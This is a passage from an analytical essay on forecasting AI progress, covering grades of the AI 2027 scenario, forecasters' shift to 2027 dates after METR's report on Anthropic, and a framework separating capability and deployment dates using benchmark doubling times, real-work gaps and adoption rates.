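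By contrast, prominent people in the industry have tended to expect too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Three of these are about use, which fits the idea that people expect adoption too soon. But the website deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and predictions often become well known because they are extreme. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

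### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it includes many numbers and dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared how fast each measure had moved with how fast it moved in the scenario. If a measure takes nine months to reach a level that it reaches in six months in the scenario, its pace is 67%.

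On average, the quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, with each category weighted equally. If each prediction is weighted equally instead, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

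In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo used newer data to raise their estimate of the pace of events to about 75% of the scenario's. At that pace, events arrive later than in the scenario, and the delay grows the further ahead one looks. Even so, the scenario, which most people in early 2025 thought wildly fast, turned out closer to events than the panel's forecasts on several measures. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion the scenario gave the largest AI company.

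A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction rather than what AI can do in practice. On the measure closest to practical ability, how much AI speeds up software research, progress was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025, and that it only reached their original estimate by the end of the year. Someone replying to the critic pointed out that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast, but higher revenue can't confirm a forecast that AI would speed up research.

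### Why the forecasters moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. One of its forecasts is for an "automated coder", a system that an AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this system was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

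In August the group added a method that does not rely on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues explain that it starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from that speedup, because a value of 1 means no help, and extrapolate the growth of the remainder, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling. The new method moved their dates only slightly earlier.

The large change came on 10 November, when the group moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The group's members now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, again if nobody deliberately slows development.

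Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They calculate from it that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A doubling gives about this figure if AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. In *AI 2027*, AI does not speed up research this much until five months later.

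Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their older model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

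The dates are close together, but most of the methods use recent information from Anthropic, so those methods could all be wrong for the same reason. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2, as Ord estimates, the same calculation gives an AI effect of about 1.3 rather than 1.7. METR says that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. The Indian Express reports that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant, while the forecast is for a system that can replace them.

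In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the move to earlier dates broadly right but too large. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks forecasters should have seen much of this months earlier from what the companies were already reporting about their own work. If a forecast moves by about three years after one report, it probably either was too late before the report or is too early now.

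In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers suggest roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance they gave for 2100.

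Different definitions can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project sets a harder standard for its system for all white-collar work, which has to be better than top experts at virtually everything, but still expects it much sooner. The panel answered before METR's report, but even in August the two groups were many years apart.

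The panel's record on benchmarks is a good reason to expect its forecast dates to move earlier, and the institute has said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress substantially. But this does not show that 2027 is right, because forecasters who underestimate how fast test scores will rise can still be correct that many occupations include work the tests don't measure.

### Amara's law

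Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, is credited with the remark that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This would happen if people were too optimistic at first and expected linear growth when the actual growth was exponential. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every two years, while people expect it to rise by 5 each year. After four years, they expect 21 and get 4. After 12 years the two are about equal, and after 20 years they expect 101 and get 1,024.

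Driverless taxis fit the first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate technology in the short run. It is too early to judge whether they fit the second half, that people underestimate it in the long run. Most of the other cases fit poorly. Forecasters underestimated solar power over both five and 15 years, and Kahn and Wiener overestimated most technologies even over 33 years. For AI since 2025, expert panels expected too little in the short run, while some company leaders expected too much. Amara's law may partly reflect the errors of different people, with promoters overestimating technology early on and sceptics underestimating it later.

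Selective memory also makes Amara's law look more accurate. People apply it to technologies such as the internet, which disappointed investors in 2000 and then changed everyday life, but seldom to human hibernation, which disappointed in both the short and the long run. And since Amara did not define the short run or the long run, a believer can always reply that the long run has not arrived. The law is a fair warning against giving up on a technology after a slow start, but it gives no reason to change a particular forecast date.

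A better rule would need many more settled forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, lists the lack of them among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. The settled forecasts are also less independent than they look. A single speedup in AI progress can push scores in mathematics, programming and many other subjects above expectations, so ten misses may provide little more information than two.

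The wording of a question can also affect a forecast more than any evidence does. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time that deployment takes. However, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. A forecaster who treated the gap as an adoption lag would add decades that the respondents did not intend.

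## How to decide whether a trend should move a date earlier or later

Past forecasters erred in both directions, so nobody can correct a new forecast just by adding or subtracting a few years. A forecaster can instead estimate three waiting times:

1. how long the technology needs to reach the required level on some measure
2. how much longer it needs to do as well in real work as it does on the measure
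3. how long people then take to adopt it

The first waiting time gives the capability date, and the sum of all three gives the deployment date. New evidence should move a date only if it changes a waiting time used to calculate that date.

### Time to the threshold

If a measure grows exponentially, the time it needs to reach a target is

time = D·log₂(target/current)

Here D is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose someone wants to know when half of all software firms will leave year-long projects to AI. On METR's measure, the best public model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so the model is 5.6 doublings short. Closing that gap would take 20 months at METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 40 months at the long-run doubling time of seven months.

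An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the doubling time, D. If the true horizon today were 20 hours rather than 40, the threshold would come one doubling (3.6 months) later. If progress is superexponential and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait falls from 20 months to 16.

### The gap between tests and real work

Suppose the longest real tasks AI can handle are one fiftieth as long as the longest test tasks it can complete, which would put them at 48 minutes today. This assumption is not extreme, since Naam puts the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI's internal work and 41-fold for Google's at an 80% success rate. If the gap stays at 50-fold, AI has to complete test tasks of 100,000 hours before it can do a real project of 2,000 hours. That takes 5.6 more doublings than if there were no gap, which adds 20 months at a D of 3.6 months.

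Naam himself notes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is two years. But this works only if ability in real work grows as fast as the test score. If that ability starts at 48 minutes and doubles once a year, it needs 11.3 doublings, or about 11 years, to reach 2,000 hours, however fast the benchmark score doubles.

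The growth rate in real work is therefore more important than the size of the gap, but much harder to measure. If the trends in OpenAI's own research tasks continued, the length of task its agents complete half the time would reach 2,000 hours in about four years. The length they complete 80% of the time doubled only every 19 months, so it would take about 20 years to reach 2,000 hours, or under six if a fifth of the tasks were impossible for any agent. Seven months of data are too little to support forecasts this long, but the range of these estimates shows how uncertain the date remains.

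### Adoption time

For the third part, a forecaster can use the logistic curve that economists fitted to the spread of hybrid corn. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) applies this curve to AI, with κ (kappa) as the speed of adoption. If adoption can eventually reach 100%, going from 5% to 50% takes 2.94/κ years, which is about ten years if κ is 0.3 and three years if κ is 1. The next table adds this adoption time to the time until the threshold, assuming for now that there is no gap between tests and real work.

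| Benchmark doubling time | Deployment date if κ = 0.3 | Deployment date if κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 13.1 years from now | 6.2 years from now |
| 3.6 months | 11.5 years from now | 4.6 years from now |

When adoption is slow, nearly halving the doubling time brings the deployment date forward by only 1.6 years out of 13. Raising κ from 0.3 to 1 brings it forward by almost seven years. Even a modest rise in κ, from 0.3 to 0.4, brings it forward by about 2.5 years, more than the faster doubling time does.

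Recent data on firms give a rough idea of κ for AI. If the ceiling is 100%, the Census Bureau's figures for American firms imply a κ of about 0.38, the ratings of S&P 500 companies' annual reports about 0.54, and McKinsey's figures for large companies that are scaling up agents about 0.59. At these values, adoption would take between five and eight years to rise from 5% to 50%. But none of these figures is about year-long projects, and firms may be slower to trust AI with those than to adopt a chatbot.

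The ceiling on how many tasks AI will ever do can matter more than the speed of adoption. Chen's midpoint assumptions have AI eventually able to do 60% of tasks and firms adopting it for 80% of those. AI would then never do more than 48% of all tasks, so there would be no date by which it does half of them. Chen presents the model as a stress test of the economy rather than a forecast, but any estimate of adoption time includes some ceiling.

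### When the waiting times overlap

Adding up the three parts assumes that nobody adopts the technology before it reaches the threshold. But many programmers already use AI for short tasks, and their firms may gradually give it longer ones.

If 5% of software firms already rely on AI for whatever projects it can handle, and κ stays at 0.3, half of firms will rely on it in 9.8 years. AI will pass the 2,000-hour threshold well before then, whether it takes 1.7 years or 3.3, so a faster doubling time does not bring the deployment date forward.

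But better systems may also spread faster. Suppose the adoption rate κ rises from 0.3 to 1 once AI can do year-long projects. Half of firms will then rely on AI after 4.1 years if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and after 5.2 years if it is seven months. Reaching the year-long threshold one year earlier now brings deployment forward by 0.7 years, because firms spend that year adopting at the faster rate.

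In this example, better AI speeds up deployment mostly by raising κ, so a forecaster needs evidence that firms adopt better systems faster. Faster adoption is plausible where AI can do its own integration work, but less so where a slow regulator or a cautious insurer causes the delay.

### Which evidence should move which date

The next table lists how common kinds of news should change each date.

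| Observation | Capability date | Deployment date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores double faster over several new models | Earlier | Earlier, if real work keeps pace | D has fallen |
| One model scores far above the trend | Earlier, once | Slightly earlier | The level has changed, but perhaps not the growth rate |
| The best models solve nearly every task in a test | No change | No change | The test has stopped measuring progress |
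| Agents do better in real work, with test scores unchanged | No change | Earlier | The gap has narrowed |
| Chips, power or data become more expensive | Later, unless spending keeps up | Later | Both training and use cost more |
| A new rule requires approval before use | No change | Later, if approval is the last obstacle | Adoption starts later or is slower |
| Connecting AI to a firm's systems becomes cheaper | No change | Earlier | κ has risen |
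| A developer withholds a finished model | No change | Later | The capability exists, but customers can't use it |

A nearly perfect score on a saturated test mostly makes the date less certain, though it can look like a reason to expect everything sooner. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a 13-month range in the date at which a model reaches any given threshold. Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities of recent models as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If a harder test shows that the saturated one failed to detect rapid progress, that result should move the capability date.

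The entries for rules also have exceptions. A rule that limits the training of new models would delay the capability date too. A rule that settles who pays for an AI system's mistakes could bring deployment forward, because some firms hold back mainly because they fear liability.

Forecasters who decide in advance what would change their minds are less likely to explain away unwelcome evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising scenarios in which advanced AI is far off. The first trigger needs to specify a success rate and whether the projects are tests or real work. The length of test tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate is only about one doubling short of two working weeks, and might reach it within months.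 But in real work at OpenAI, agents still fail most tasks of four to eight hours.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend using different evidence for different decisions. They argue that safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, while help for workers can wait for observed changes in jobs and productivity. A security agency therefore needs the capability date and a ministry of labour needs the deployment date, so the same news may give only one of them a reason to act.

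### Choosing between a recent and a long-run trend

When a trend appears to speed up, forecasters have to decide how far to trust the most recent data. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours. Extending the trend from there to September 2026 would have given 11 hours at the 210-day rate and 22 hours at the 135-day rate. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, though on a different set of tasks.

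Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, which implies a doubling about every 5.7 months. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be above 40 hours, and GPT-6 Astra reached about that level by September.

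Both forecasters gave too little weight to recent data. But they were forecasting the same run of progress, so their errors are little more than one piece of evidence about how to forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, which is another reason not to rely on recent data alone.

A standard way to combine two uncertain estimates makes the choice less arbitrary. Let c be the typical size of a real change in the growth rate, and e the standard error of the recent growth rate. If the long-run rate is well known and both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, then

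weight on the recent trend = c² / (c² + e²)

The long-run trend gets the remaining weight. Its doubling time of seven months equals 1.7 doublings a year, and the recent trend's 3.6 months equals 3.3. If c and e are both 0.8, each trend gets half the weight, which gives 2.5 doublings a year and a wait of 27 months to reach the 2,000-hour threshold. If more data halve e to 0.4, the recent trend gets 80% of the weight and the wait falls to 22.5 months.

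A forecaster can estimate e from the data but has to choose c largely by judgement. A known cause for the acceleration is a good reason to choose a higher c. AI companies began large-scale reinforcement learning around the time of the first acceleration, and their own systems now help with research. But how long an acceleration lasts depends on its cause. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, the new rate will last only as long as the inputs keep growing at their new pace.

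The formula also assumes that nobody chose the date of the break after looking at the data. If someone tries ten independent dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true risk is lower. A break is more convincing if it persists in later models or also appears in a measure built from other tasks. METR acknowledged in January that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

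A jump in a trend's level can also look like a change in its slope. At about four points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per doubling of time horizons, a one-off gain of five points brings every later milestone forward by about 4.5 months but does not speed up later progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor (dprkay, 2026) had an AI system redraw the main chart from METR's report on Anthropic in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted quite well, whereas METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times.

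These fits differ less in practice than the debate about them suggests. Progress that would take 40 months at the old rate takes 21 months at 1.9 times that rate, 25 months at 1.63 times and 29 months at Ord's 1.4 times. All three bring the date forward by 11 to 19 months, but none of them measures how much faster AI is improving at real work.

### When to average over several models

If the data can't show which of several models is right, averaging their forecasts is usually better than picking one, as long as the forecasts are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Suppose two forecasts each have a typical error of 12 months. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a typical error of 8.5 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error only falls to 11.7 months, so the second forecast adds almost nothing. The AI Futures Project's new forecasts are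 closer to the second case because they mostly rely on the same information from Anthropic.

A forecaster can't average the dates from several models if one of them has a ceiling below the threshold, because that model gives no date. The forecaster can still average the probabilities. Suppose they assign 50% to a model that reaches the threshold in 20 months, 30% to one that takes 40 months, and 20% to one that never reaches it. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 50% within two years and 80% within four.

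Averaging one person's capability date with another's deployment date is also a mistake, because the midpoint is not a forecast of either.

A single central date can be a bad basis for a plan even when it is a sound average. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan must work whether the crucial events in AI come by the end of 2027 or later, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a great deal.

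### A fast view and a slow view of AI

People who hold the fast view have become much more alarmed since METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who now expects an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls Christiano's view an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

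The fast view holds that doubling times are short and may get shorter, and that ability in real work keeps pace with test scores. It also requires very little adoption, because the systems most important to it would do AI research inside the companies that build them. κ therefore hardly affects the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

In support of the slow view, Naam argues that test scores overstate real ability by a growing factor. He also doubts that AI can sustain an acceleration by improving itself, and estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies a factor of a little under two if Anthropic's staff are right about their own productivity, or about three and a half if their productivity has only doubled. All these estimates put the feedback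 below the threshold for sustained acceleration, but they differ widely on how far below. Naam still expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong, as earlier sceptics were.

Narayanan and Kapoor's slow view relies mainly on a low κ instead, so it is compatible with much of the fast view's claims about test scores.

The next table uses year-long software projects as an example. The first row uses fairly fast assumptions: a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant 50-fold gap and a κ of 1. Each of the next three rows changes one of these to a slower value.

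| Assumptions | Time until half of firms use it | Added wait |
|---|---|---|
| All fast | 6.3 years | – |
| Benchmark doubling time of 7 months | 9.5 years | 3.2 years |
| Ability in real work doubles once a year | 14.2 years | 7.9 years |
| κ of 0.3 | 13.2 years | 6.9 years |
| Slow growth in real work and slow adoption | 21.1 years | 14.8 years |

The benchmark doubling time gets the most attention but makes the least difference. The other two parameters, κ and the doubling time of AI's ability in real work, have similar effects, and slightly different values would reverse their order. But the two sides also disagree about whether AI can take over research at its own developer, and κ doesn't affect that question. They therefore differ most on the doubling time of AI's ability in real work.

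In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect artificial general intelligence soon but expect the physical world to change slowly afterwards. To compare views, she asks how much progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each calendar year once AI can do all of their scientists' intellectual work, measured in years of progress at the old human pace. On the fastest view, centuries of progress would soon take months or less, while many sceptics expect a modest speed-up or none.

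Her question is useful for people who already agree about when AI will be able to do scientists' work, but it can't be tested until AI can do that work. She also notes that people who expect AGI soonest often have a milder kind in mind, so part of the long delay they expect afterwards comes from how they define AGI.

Forecasters can already test the real-work doubling time. OpenAI has published success rates by task length for several months, and other companies could do the same. The most useful records would cover several generations of models on comparable tasks and mark the tasks that no agent could have done. Naam has called for this kind of transparency, and Cotra told Mother Jones that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence. If agents' 80% horizon in real work began to double every four or five months and did so for a year, Naam's case would be much weaker, while Narayanan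 and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption would remain largely untested. If the horizon kept doubling only every 19 months while benchmark scores rose as before, forecasters would have good reason to move the 2027 dates later.
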